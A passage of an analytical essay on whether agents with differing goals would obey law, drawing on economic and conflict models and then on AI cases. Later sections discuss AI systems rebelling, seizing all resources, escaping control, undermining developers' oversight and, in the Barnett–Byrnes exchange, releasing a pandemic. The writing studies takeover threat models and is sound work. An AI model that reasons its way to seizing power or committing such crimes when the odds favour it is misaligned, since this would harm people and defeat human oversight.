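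A ruler may accept limits and still leave most people unprotected. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and keep it. They have reason to doubt that he will pay them once he has won, so he can recruit more of them by setting up a court or council of supporters that could bring him down if he cheated. The council gives him a strong reason to keep his word to its members, but not to anyone else.

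### An agreed list of wrongs

Agents that punish together have to agree on what deserves punishment. Suppose A builds ships, B proves theorems, and both buy from the same supplier. A considers late timber as bad as theft. B doesn't mind waiting but is furious when the supplier copies its proofs and sells them. If each boycotts the supplier only over what it resents, the supplier never loses more than one customer at a time and may find cheating worthwhile.

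*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models this problem as a market with no police force, where the only penalty for a seller who does wrong is that buyers stop dealing with them. Buyers have different standards, and a boycott deters the seller only if enough of them join. An institution solves this by classifying conduct as wrongful or acceptable for everyone. When buyer A boycotts the seller over late timber, or buyer B does so over stolen proofs, the boycott then serves as a signal to the other buyer. Hadfield and Weingast regard this shared classification, backed by punishment that the buyers carry out themselves, as enough for a legal order.

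*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, by Hadfield and Weingast, criticizes many social scientists for equating law with a stable government that can enforce its rules. That skips the hard question of why anyone helps to enforce the rules at all, as does assuming that people just like punishing wrongdoers. The paper's model is encouraging for the claim about agents with different goals because the agents don't have to share values. They need only expect to gain by treating the same list of rules as authoritative.

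A can have reason to help enforce the list even if it thinks most of the list is silly, or even unjust. Suppose A would lose 6 units a year to cheats if nothing deterred them. To help enforce the list, A has to join two boycotts a year, losing 1 unit in each, and the boycotts would fail without it. If the list covers a share *q* of the wrongs that hurt A, then A saves 6*q* units a year by joining and loses 2, so it joins if *q* is more than a third.

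A's willingness to boycott also depends on what it expects others to do, since a boycott by A alone is wasted. This explains several familiar features of law. Rulings have to be public and reasonably clear, so that A knows what B has heard. There can be only one authoritative list, or the boycotters will split. The rules have to be stable and general, because A makes sacrifices now for protection against wrongs that haven't happened yet and may take a form nobody has thought of. And A must be able to bring its own complaints and argue about how the rules apply to them, or it has no reason to think the list will keep covering what it cares about.

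By the same arithmetic, an agent that depends on the good rules may have to go on enforcing bad ones, since refusing would weaken everyone's confidence in the rest. The list has to offer a third of A's losses only because the others need A, so an agent whose boycott would hurt nobody can't ask for much in return for joining. Hanson's retiree, with little to sell and modest savings to spend, would be close to that position.

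### Merchants who may have managed without the state

Economists' most cited example of law without a state is the medieval law merchant, a body of commercial rules that merchants supposedly developed and applied themselves. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, used it to show how reputation could work among traders who rarely met twice. If Antonio cheats Bassanio at a fair and leaves, Bassanio may never see him again. The next merchant Antonio meets could punish him by refusing to trade, but only if that merchant knew about the cheating, and no merchant can keep track of everyone.

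Milgrom and colleagues' solution is a private judge who keeps records but has no power to seize anything. Before trading, a merchant pays the judge to find out whether his partner has any unpaid judgments against him. If the partner then cheats him, the merchant can complain, and the judge may award damages. The partner can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal and tells other merchants who ask. Only merchants who asked beforehand can complain, which gives them a reason to pay for information that mostly helps to discipline other people's partners. According to Milgrom and colleagues, the system leads merchants to behave honestly, punish cheats, check their partners' records, give evidence and pay what they owe, though each of these may cost them something.

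A merchant pays a judgment to keep trading. If the fairs bring him 1.5 units a year after paying for his inquiries, and his discount factor is 0.9, his future there is worth 13.5 units today, so he will pay any smaller judgment. He would pay nothing on his last trip, because he would have no future trade to lose.

The model is sound, but its account of the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century, is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on what the public authorities did. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) reports that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. The legal historian Emily Kadens goes further in *The Medieval Law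 Merchant*, calling the whole story a myth and arguing that merchants had little need for a special law of their own. So the fairs are poor evidence that traders can do without a public authority, even if the mechanism could work elsewhere.

Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders has held up better, though it is also disputed. These eleventh-century Jewish merchants traded around the Mediterranean and left letters in the Cairo Geniza, a store of old documents in a synagogue. They relied on agents in distant ports who could easily have stolen from them. Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition, told one another who had cheated, and all refused to employ the culprit. Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*, calls this a perfect example of order without law.

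Suppose an agent works for ten merchants in turn, earns 2 units a year more than he could elsewhere, and has a chance to steal 12 units. If only the merchant he robs stops hiring him, he loses about a tenth of his future extra earnings, worth 1.8 units today at a discount factor of 0.9, so he is better off stealing. If all ten stop hiring him, he loses 18 units and is better off staying honest.

Greif also had the neatest answer in this literature to why the other nine merchants would refuse to hire the thief. An agent with a bad name expects little future work, so he has less to lose by stealing again. A merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest and does better to hire someone else. Refusing to hire him is therefore in each merchant's own interest, and no one has to make a sacrifice for the merchant who was robbed.

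Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, re-examined the documents and concluded that none of the examples offered as evidence of a coalition shows that one existed. They accept that some of the Maghribi traders benefited from a web of trusted associates, but find that the traders also used the formal legal system to enforce agency agreements in long-distance trade. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the courts played only a marginal role in this trade and that his critics were counting legal actions unrelated to it. In a later reply, *The Maghribi traders*, he complained that they had referred to a single legal case in nine different ways and repeated it 13 times across 16 footnotes.

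The point about the footnotes is fair, but it doesn't establish that the coalition existed. A cheated merchant could complain to his friends and also go to court, and the surviving letters won't always show which the agent feared. Hadfield and Weingast list other places where people apparently kept a legal order without a central enforcer, including medieval Iceland and California during the Gold Rush, so the general idea doesn't depend on the Maghribis. If Greif is right about them, though, the coalition protected its own members, and its threats gave an agent no reason to deal honestly with anyone else.

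## Does caring more about the future favour compliance or conquest?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient agents keep the peace because the victim of a raid is still there the next year and can raid back. An agent that can get rid of its neighbour for good instead weighs the losses from one fight against many years of owning the neighbour's land with nobody to guard it from, so it has more reason to fight the more it cares about those years.

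Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that caring more about the future can harm cooperation in a model of conflict over time. Agents in the model waste more resources when they value the future more, when their resources could grow faster, when they start out richer and when fighting is more effective. In Barnett's argument, valuing the future is supposed to make agents law-abiding. But agents in the model cannot settle, so the result doesn't show whether patient agents would prefer to make a deal.

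### Fighting to stop paying for arms

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, find that patience favours war even when the agents can settle. Suppose two equally strong agents claim a field that yields 100 coins a year. Each spends 10 coins a year on arms, since it would lose its share without them. If they settle, they split the harvest and each has 40 coins left after paying for arms. If they fight, the war destroys 20 coins' worth of this year's harvest and the winner takes the other 80. From next year, the winner keeps the whole harvest and can stop buying arms because it has no rival, while the loser gets nothing this year or later.

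Each agent has an even chance of winning. With a discount factor of δ, settling every year is worth

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40/(1 − δ),

and fighting now is worth, on average,

½ × 80 − 10 + ½ × 100 × δ/(1 − δ) = 30 + 50δ/(1 − δ).

Fighting therefore costs an agent 10 coins this year and gains it an average of 10 coins in every later year, because nobody is buying arms any more. Fighting is worthwhile when 10δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 10, which is true when δ is above 0.5.

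| Discount factor | Value of settling every year | Average value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 480 |

For a prize *Y*, arms costing *e* for each agent and a war that destroys a share *s* of one year's prize, the same steps give

δ/(1 − δ) > *sY*/(2*e*).

McBride and Skaperdas write the condition as a threshold that also covers agents with unequal arms. War is worthwhile when δ is above *sY*/(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *sY*). In the example, this threshold is 20/(10 + 10 + 20), or 0.5 again.

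The agents can divide the harvest in a way that both prefer to war if their discount factor is 0.3, but not if it is 0.9. The field yields 100 coins a year. At 0.3, each agent would accept as little as 46 coins a year. At 0.9, each would need at least 58 to give up its chance of winning everything, so together they would need at least 116.

In this model, peace is easier to keep when war is more destructive and harder to keep when arms cost more. If war destroyed a whole year's harvest, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. If each agent had to spend 20 coins a year on arms instead of 10, it would fall to 0.33. An arms race can therefore lead to war even if it gives neither side an advantage, because both want to stop paying for arms.

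In an appendix, McBride and Skaperdas let the agents choose how much to arm. Patient agents arm more heavily because victory is worth more to them, and this makes armed peace even less attractive. When each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the arms, and war destroys a fifth of one harvest, the threshold is only about 0.26. But this version is hard to take literally when agents are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a war that destroys half the harvest, each agent would spend about 238 coins a year on arms while sharing a harvest of 100, which is unsustainable.

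The model also assumes that agents care only about averages. At a discount factor of 0.9, the winner of the war gets 970 coins in today's terms and the loser loses 10. An agent that dislikes risk might well prefer a guaranteed 400. Barnett points out that attempts to seize power often fail, but that alone doesn't rule out the war, because half of the attempts in this model fail and fighting still yields more on average.

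Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, study two groups that contest their country's land and can sell what it produces abroad. A country at war has less to sell, so large gains from trade can make settlement better for both groups than fighting. But open conflict is always an equilibrium in their model, and the more the groups value the future, the more likely it is to be the only equilibrium, including in cases where both would be better off settling.

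### A test with students

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer paired the students and gave each pair a prize of 100 points a round. Each student paid a fee of 30 points, which stood for arms, and chose once between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each earned 20 points a round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in any later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and earned nothing after that.

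After each round, the pair continued with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which the students knew when they chose. This probability serves as the discount factor, and with these payoffs flipping earns more on average when the probability is above one third.

| Chance of another round | Average points from splitting | Average points from flipping | Choices to flip | Pairs that both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
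| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Each row covers 384 choices. One group of students faced the probabilities in rising order, another in falling order and a third in both orders. In every group, students flipped significantly more often when there might be another round, but the difference between 0.5 and 0.75 was significant only in the first group. Individually, 39 of the 72 students flipped more often at both 0.5 and 0.75 than at zero, five never flipped and three always did.

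This is decent evidence that people will gamble on a decisive fight when the future makes the gamble worthwhile, but poor evidence about how often real conflicts are like that. The software guaranteed that the winner would be safe for ever, which a real conqueror can't be sure of. The students also couldn't negotiate, disarm or take revenge. Nor were they tempted to betray anyone, because at the higher probabilities both members of a pair did better on average if somebody flipped. At a probability of zero, flipping cut the average payoff from 20 points to 5, yet more than a quarter of choices were flips, so some students may have enjoyed the gamble or misunderstood the game.

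### Deals that a stronger rival would break

War destroys things, so there is nearly always some deal that both sides would prefer to it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that this holds for rational states under very broad conditions. He argues that they may still fight because they have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or because of the commitment problem, which also kept the more productive agent in the earlier example from buying off its armed neighbour.

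Fear of a rival's growing power is the clearest case. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 coins a year and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the income stream is worth 1,000 coins today. A war would destroy a tenth of that and give the rest to the winner. A would have a 70% chance of winning this year, but B is growing stronger so fast that A's chance would be only 30% from next year.

Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 900, or 630 coins, to A. If A waits, B can get 630 by fighting next year, so A can't expect to keep more than 370 from then on. Even if B gave A all 100 of this year's coins, waiting would be worth only 100 + 0.9 × 370, or 433, so A attacks.

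Both would be better off if B paid A 65 coins a year for ever. That would be worth 650 to A and 350 to B, which expects only 270 from a war this year. But A knows B would break a promise to pay this, because once B is strong it can get 630 by fighting. Patience makes matters worse here too. If both had a discount factor below about 0.59, A would care enough about this year's 100 coins to take them and let B grow strong.

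The speed of the change causes the trouble. If A's chance of winning fell to 65% and stayed there, B could easily offer A enough to keep the peace. Fearon had distinguished three kinds of commitment problem: wars to stop a rival's rise, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as a strategic piece of land. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in all three. He also identifies a distinct mechanism, which depends on how the cost of deterring a rival for ever compares with the cost of trying to eliminate it. The contest over the field involves this second mechanism.

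In the example with A and B, a large enough payment could also have prevented the war. A would have accepted about 297 coins this year, and B would have gained by paying that much, but B had only 100. A lender could have supplied the rest, but only if it could make B repay once B was strong.

A attacks because it expects B to overtake it, whereas Barnett suggests that agents who expect newer ones to overtake them would avoid setting a precedent for robbing the obsolete. That precedent would restrain A only if A were already unable to stop B, or if B's later conduct depended on how A had treated others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligent AI. Such a large, sudden jump in power would fit Powell's condition well,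 though the prediction also depends on rivals expecting the jump and being able to prevent it.

Historical wars give the theory some support. Powell cites Fearon's count of 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fighters usually know a lot about each other's strength after a few years, so misjudgement is a weak explanation for wars this long. Powell also points to Britain in 1939, which became readier to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

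Neither example shows that patience was responsible. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that people in ethnic and religious conflicts often value the future highly because they identify with the future of their group or with salvation, but they don't measure this. Their better example, from an earlier version of the paper (McBride and Skaperdas 2009), is that the Allies in the Second World War wanted to crush Germany so thoroughly that it couldn't come back as it had after the First. This matches the motive in the model, but the Allies had many other reasons to want a complete victory.

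### Where patience does encourage restraint

McBride and Skaperdas took their three continuation probabilities from Dal Bó's experiment in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, in which students played the prisoner's dilemma. In that experiment, a longer future had the opposite effect, and students cooperated four times as often when there was a 0.75 chance of another round as in games they played only once.

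That result has held up. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. It estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with moderate temptations, depending on how likely the game was to continue and how many such games they had already played.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
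|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to how long the game will last, while beginners hardly do. People seem to learn from playing that restraint benefits them in long games but not in short ones.

A long future still doesn't guarantee cooperation. In experiments, subjects had a cooperation rate of 49% by the seventh game where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 14% where it couldn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that players also need some protection in case they are wrong about their partners. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be an equilibrium once the discount factor reaches 0.5. But an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to follow grim trigger or to raid every year should hold back only if the discount factor is at least 0.6. In one set of games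 with a continuation probability of 0.75, where a betrayed player lost especially heavily, cooperation was very low even though it could have been an equilibrium.

In these experiments, a player can still retaliate with full power in the next round, however badly it was betrayed. The experiments therefore show how patience affects behaviour among agents that can't eliminate one another, and they don't contradict McBride and Skaperdas's results.

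Evidence from governments also suggests that patience favours compliance. Olson argued that a ruler who expects to tax his subjects for decades has reason not to rob them now. Clague, Keefer and colleagues tested this in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), using data on property rights from 1969 to 1990. They couldn't observe how far ahead an autocrat planned, so they used his years in power as a substitute. New autocrats have less reason to plan ahead because they are more likely to face a coup attempt. In their records, the chance of an attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth.

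Clague and colleagues used six measures of property and contract rights, including investors' ratings of political risk, bankers' ratings of the risk of default, inflation, and the share of money that people kept in banks. Longer-serving autocrats did better on all six after allowing for national income, though only three of the relationships were statistically significant. The results were similar when they measured how long a ruling party or family, rather than a single leader, had held power.

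Long tenure might be a result of good policy rather than its cause. Clague and colleagues reply that reverse causation should instead link long tenure to bad policy, because an insecure autocrat can seize assets to pay his soldiers and so stay in power longer. That is reasonable, but it also describes rulers who steal because they want a long future in power.

A bigger worry is that the sample leaves out most communist countries, where ruling parties often lasted for decades without respecting private property in industry or land. Including them could have considerably weakened the relationship between property rights and how long the ruling group lasted. Several of the measures also reflect the experience of foreign investors and bankers, whose property may be safe even where peasants' property is not.

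Even taken at face value, the results concern how a ruler treats people he already controls. An autocrat in his fifteenth year has usually dealt with his rivals. Like the agent that won the field, he has every reason to protect what he controls. His respect for his subjects' property is weak evidence of how he would treat a neighbour or a general who could challenge him. The same long horizon might have led him to destroy his rivals first and protect property afterwards.

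### Can the loser come back?

In the contest over the field, war is attractive because the loser never recovers. If the loser recovered fully by the next year, the winner would gain nothing lasting, and settling would be better at every discount factor. Between these extremes, suppose the loser has a fixed chance each year of recovering, which would return the two to their armed peace. That chance reduces the value of victory just as impatience does. War is better than settling only if the discount factor multiplied by the chance that the loser stays down for another year is above 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the yearly chance of recovery has to be greater than about 44% to prevent the war, so a small chance will not deter a patient attacker.

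Suppressing the loser may also be expensive. If the winner had to spend 20 coins a year on guards, as much as the two agents together used to spend on arms, victory would save nothing and neither agent would fight. Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge that conflict could lose its appeal in their model if the loser could start another fight.

Once the victim was gone, other agents could still punish the attacker, for example with a boycott like the merchants', but they would need their own reason to do so.

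The agents' other option is to disarm. If both could do so safely, each would get 50 coins a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 500, compared with 480 for war and 400 for armed peace. The threat of later retaliation can't enforce this deal, because an agent that secretly rearmed could destroy the other before it could respond. Somebody has to inspect and enforce, and McBride and Skaperdas suggest that this may require courts and other third parties. They expect agents who value the future more to have a stronger incentive to build such institutions.

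Caring more about the future favours compliance if the alternative is armed peace, because a patient agent gives more weight to the years of paying for arms that law would spare it. It doesn't necessarily do so if the alternative is war. In the example, war leaves each agent 20 coins worse off than enforced disarmament, however patient it is, because it bears the destruction and pays for the arms only once. Suppose a court costs each agent 3 coins a year. With a discount factor of 0.5, that comes to 6 coins in today's terms, so the agents would rather pay for the court than fight. With a discount factor of 0.9, it comes to 30 coins, so they would rather fight. Under these assumptions, the more patient the agents are, the cheaper the court must be for them to prefer it to war.

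Where a court already exists, a patient agent may sue to get the finality it would otherwise seek through war. McBride and Skaperdas point out in their 2009 version that settling a dispute privately can invite more claims, while winning in court strengthens the winner's rights for years and may spare it future legal fees. Caring more about the future can therefore make an agent more inclined to sue. The loser of a lawsuit over the field has to give up the field, but it survives and keeps its other property.

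## Which goals make lawful conduct the better choice?

In the contest over the field, each agent wanted as many coins as possible on average, so it could gain from a war that it was equally likely to lose. Agents with other goals would weigh the same war differently. Suppose an agent that obeys the law will end up with a share *s* of all the resources there are. It could instead make a bid for everything, which succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If *u* is its utility function, and having nothing has a utility of zero, the agent complies when

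*u*(*s*) > *p* × *u*(1).

Suppose an agent can accept a lawful share of 1% of all resources, or make a bid for everything that succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If its utility is linear in resources, so that twice as much is twice as good, it complies only if *p* is below 1%. An agent with square-root utility needs four times as much to be twice as well off. It complies if *p* is below 10%, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. An agent that is fully satisfied by 1% gains nothing from the other 99%, so it complies whenever the bid could fail.

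The result changes if the agent expects its lawful share to grow, or if it could keep something after a failed bid. Each agent complies if its chance of success is below the threshold in the table.

| Utility | Lawful share of 1% | Lawful share that grows to 5% | Share of 1%, and a failed bid leaves half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Square root | 10% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Fully satisfied by 1% | Always complies | Always complies | Always complies |

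Economic growth gives the linear and square-root agents more reason to obey the law only if their share of the economy grows. If the whole economy doubles and an agent still has 1% of it, the prize for conquest has doubled too, so these agents behave as before. General growth helps only with agents that can be satisfied, since it may give them enough. Growth can also make an agent more dangerous. If its share will rise from 1% to 5% while its chance of winning rises from 0.5% to 8%, a linear agent obeys now and attempts conquest later. And if they would lose nothing by failing, both the linear and the square-root agent should attempt it however poor their chances.

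If a hundred equally strong agents each held 1% of all resources, none would have more than a 1% chance of beating all the others. Fighting would also destroy some of the resources, so even agents that value resources linearly would do better under a law that works. Lawful conduct is harder to secure from an agent whose chance of winning is much larger than its lawful share.

### Goals that a small share can satisfy

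In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon considers agents that want up to *n* copies of some genome. If *n* is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough, and the agent would rather have that for certain than take a 10% chance of getting everything. If making *n* copies would use up the whole universe, the 10% chance is worth a hundred billion times as much as the trillionth, so the agent gambles. Both agents want copies of the same genome, so to predict whether each will obey the law, one has to know how many copies would be enough for it.

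An agent can also be cautious even if its utility has no upper limit. Suppose an agent values every theorem equally but proves the easy ones first, so it needs four times as many computers to prove twice as many theorems. Its utility then grows with the square root of its resources. A paperclip maker may not face these diminishing returns, because the second tonne of steel makes as many paperclips as the first.

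Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers deliberately train AI systems to value extra resources less and less, so that a modest wage would keep them from rebelling. In its main example, an agent with wealth of *w* dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which never exceeds 1 however rich the agent gets. The agent thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that people have a 51% chance of actually paying what they promise. It cooperates for a payment of *x* dollars if

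0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5.

Forethought estimates that the agent would need a payment of about $394, equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. A linear agent with the same doubts would need about 98% of the universe. But no sum would be enough if the first agent thought people were less likely to pay than it was to win. So even an agent that would be fully satisfied with 1% of the universe complies only if it is more confident of getting its lawful share than of winning.

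Modest wants give an agent a reason to avoid risky bids for power, but not a reason to avoid petty theft. Forethought compares a 51% chance of that $394 wage with a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10. The agent in the example prefers the wage, but one that is much more easily satisfied would steal, because $10 is nearly as good to it as $394 and the theft is more likely to succeed.

Forethought proposes that developers build such agents, but does not assume that agents with arbitrary goals would turn out this way. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, instead considers wants that AI systems may pick up by accident in training, such as wanting a high score from whatever grades their work. Developers could easily satisfy many of these wants, as long as the developers don't catch the system undermining their control.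 The post compares such wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal to eat, so most stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without doing so.

An agent may have an ambitious goal as well as modest ones that take few resources to satisfy. The post warns that feeding people who are fundamentally opposed to a regime can give them time and energy to organise a rebellion. Its example is an AI whose motives are 90% modest and 10% ambitious. Once the developers have satisfied the modest motives, the AI has only its ambition left to act on, although it would still hate to be caught.

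An agent's reason to obey the law can depend heavily on what it would lose in a failed attempt to seize all resources. Suppose it gets 0.9 units of utility from a want that the law fully satisfies, and up to 0.1 more in proportion to its share of all resources. With a 1% share, obeying the law gives it 0.901, and a successful seizure gives it 1. If failure would leave it with nothing, it complies as long as its chance of success is below about 90%. If failure would take only its resources and leave that want satisfied, it complies only when its chance is below 1%, as would an agent whose utility is linear in resources. A legal order that met everyone's basic wants unconditionally would be kinder, but it would remove this reason for ambitious agents to comply.

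Somebody also has to find out which of an agent's wants are easy to satisfy. When the post's author offered payments to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, it generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose. Two trials can't show whether the denials were accurate.

### Taking what an agent doesn't value

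An agent that seeks resources can threaten property that it doesn't value for its own sake. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally.

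They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back whatever resources it uses and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about a region in which the agent could have a cheap lunch:

1. If the agent is indifferent to the region and the cheap lunch fits with one of its best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
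2. If those resources would also let an indifferent agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. This is still true if the agent cares about the region, as long as what it gains elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's condition could matter to it.

In their "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. An agent can burn a bit to release one unit of energy, and use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its garden, which has four 0s, and doesn't care about its neighbour's four bits. Using only the garden, it can burn two bits to change the other two into 1s. If it burns the neighbour's bits instead, it gets four 1s. If it also valued leaving the neighbour's row untouched as much as one 1 in its garden, it would still burn the row, because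 doing so gains it two more 1s. If it valued leaving the row untouched as much as three 1s, it would leave the row alone.

The mathematics adds little to the assumptions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to people who already find the argument obvious. Law affects whether an agent gains more by taking resources than it uses up in doing so. If a neighbour can sue for more than the resources are worth, the agent loses by taking them and the theorems don't apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade as long as trade brings it more than force. They consider this a reasonable assumption about a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

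The model has only one decision-maker and treats any other agents as part of the environment, so it can't show how a group might make theft unprofitable. The decision-maker knows what each of its actions will lead to, so the model also can't show how an agent would weigh a risky bid. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad includes the model among the formal results whose importance he doubts.

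In the model, a satisfied agent is one that already has all it wants. The second result doesn't apply to such an agent, because it requires the extra resources to make the agent better off. The first result still applies. A satisfied agent neither gains nor loses by burning its neighbour's bits, so it has no preference between burning them and leaving them alone. Even a small risk of punishment would make it leave them alone, but somebody has to create that risk.

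### Goals about rank, the present moment or harm

Some agents are positional, meaning they want to have more than other agents do. In the earlier example, a raider gained 4 units, the victim lost 6, and a court fined the raider 5. An agent that wanted only goods for itself would lose 1 unit by raiding. A positional agent that wanted to be as far ahead of its victim as possible would improve its relative position by 5 units, because its own total would fall by 1 and the victim's by 6. The fine would have to be more than 10 units to deter the positional agent.

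A positional agent may still support the law if it is already ahead, since secure property protects its lead. If two positional agents, A and B, each care only about being ahead of the other, they want exactly opposite things. A commenter on Barnett's post, aogara, pointed out that cooperation is then impossible, but that agents can cooperate if they agree that some outcomes are better than others. If A and B also want to stay ahead of C, both have a reason to avoid a ruinous fight that would leave C in front.

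An agent with very short-term goals won't plan a long conspiracy. Salamon suggests an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, which would take several seconds. But such an agent also won't plant an orchard or worry about retaliation next year, so it has little reason not to steal an unguarded purse. Salamon also doubts that the design would be easy to get right, because the agent might tamper with whatever clock its designers used to define a second.

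An agent that values harm or rule-breaking in itself gets nothing from lawful trade. Barnett excludes such agents from the claim and thinks that, outside contrived examples, they are a small subset of all possible agents. Agents that want to steal for the sake of stealing may be rare, but many less peculiar goals concern what other people do with their own property. One person might want every old forest left standing, including the ones she doesn't own, and another might want all copies of a heretical book burnt. Neither enjoys breaking rules, but a law that leaves the decision to owners lets those owners refuse them. They could buy the forest or the books, or campaign to change the law, but if that failed they might still prefer to break it. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares even slightly about a region leaves at most one 0 in it, whatever the people who live there would prefer.

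The meaning of "most agents" is also unclear. Tarsney's model draws utility functions at random, but real agents get their goals from evolution, upbringing or a designer, and competition then removes some of those agents. Barnett doesn't say how likely each kind of goal is, so a claim about the vast majority of possible agents is weak evidence about the agents one is likely to meet.

### Would a paperclip maximiser stay within the law?

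Barnett defended his view in December 2024 in an exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had commented on his post. Barnett had argued that denying AIs legal rights would lead to an arms race of mistrust between people and AIs. Byrnes compared this to arguing that we should give burglars money so they no longer have to sneak around at night. He argued that a capable agent that wants something the law forbids will look hard for a secret way to get it, wherever the legal limits are set. He had first written that the agent would act deceptively, but after Barnett objected, he changed this and conceded that the agent might not find a good plan.

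Barnett chose a paperclip maximiser as his test case because it clearly doesn't have friendly values. He argued that if its abilities were roughly human, theft, fraud or violence would probably get it imprisoned or switched off, which would stop it from making paperclips, so it would do better to earn them lawfully.

Byrnes replied that owning property would get the agent more paperclips, but that also being able to start a pandemic, which wouldn't make machines ill, could get it more still. In his example, people are managing their side of a contract badly. The agent could expect to double its wealth if they died, and it has a 40% chance of being caught.

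Whether this crime is worth committing depends on the agent's utility function. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of getting away with it, which would double its wealth, and loses everything if caught. If its utility is linear in wealth, the crime's expected utility is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 times its current utility, so it goes ahead. If its utility is the square root of its wealth, the expected utility is 0.6 × 1.41, or 0.85 times its current utility, so it obeys the law. The square-root agent would need a 71% chance of escaping detection, while the linear agent needs only 50%. Byrnes is therefore right about the paperclip maximiser, which is linear as people usually describe it, but his example doesn't show that agents in general would do the same.

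When the crime is releasing a pandemic, though, it hardly matters what most agents would do. Byrnes notes that it would be enough if only a tiny fraction of AIs stood to benefit from one. If one agent in a thousand would release a pandemic, a population of 5,000 has about five who would. Compliance by nearly everyone may be enough to protect property, because a market can survive a few thieves, but it isn't enough where a single agent can harm everybody.

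Barnett answered that in the short run a pandemic would cause a recession and the survivors would strike back. In the long run, he thought, people would matter too little to be worth attacking, just as hunter-gatherers today hardly ever get in the way of anyone else's plans. This explains why an agent might not bother to remove people as rivals, but not why it would leave them their land. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even if there are far more resources elsewhere, an indifferent agent will also take the ones people have, unless taking them would use more resources than it would gain. Barnett considered the comparison with wild animals, which lose their habitat even though no one wishes them harm. He replied that people, unlike animals, can negotiate agreements and might enhance their own abilities to keep up.

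Barnett also relied on Fearon's argument that rational parties nearly always have some deal that both prefer to fighting. In Byrnes's example, the deal would be a ransom in which people doubled the agent's wealth and it agreed not to release the pandemic. That agent or another could come back five minutes later and demand far more. An agent might also be able to commit the crime secretly but not to threaten it publicly, and then there would be no bargaining. In Byrnes's bleakest version, overwhelmingly strong AIs offer people a painless death if they don't resist, which both sides might still prefer to a war.

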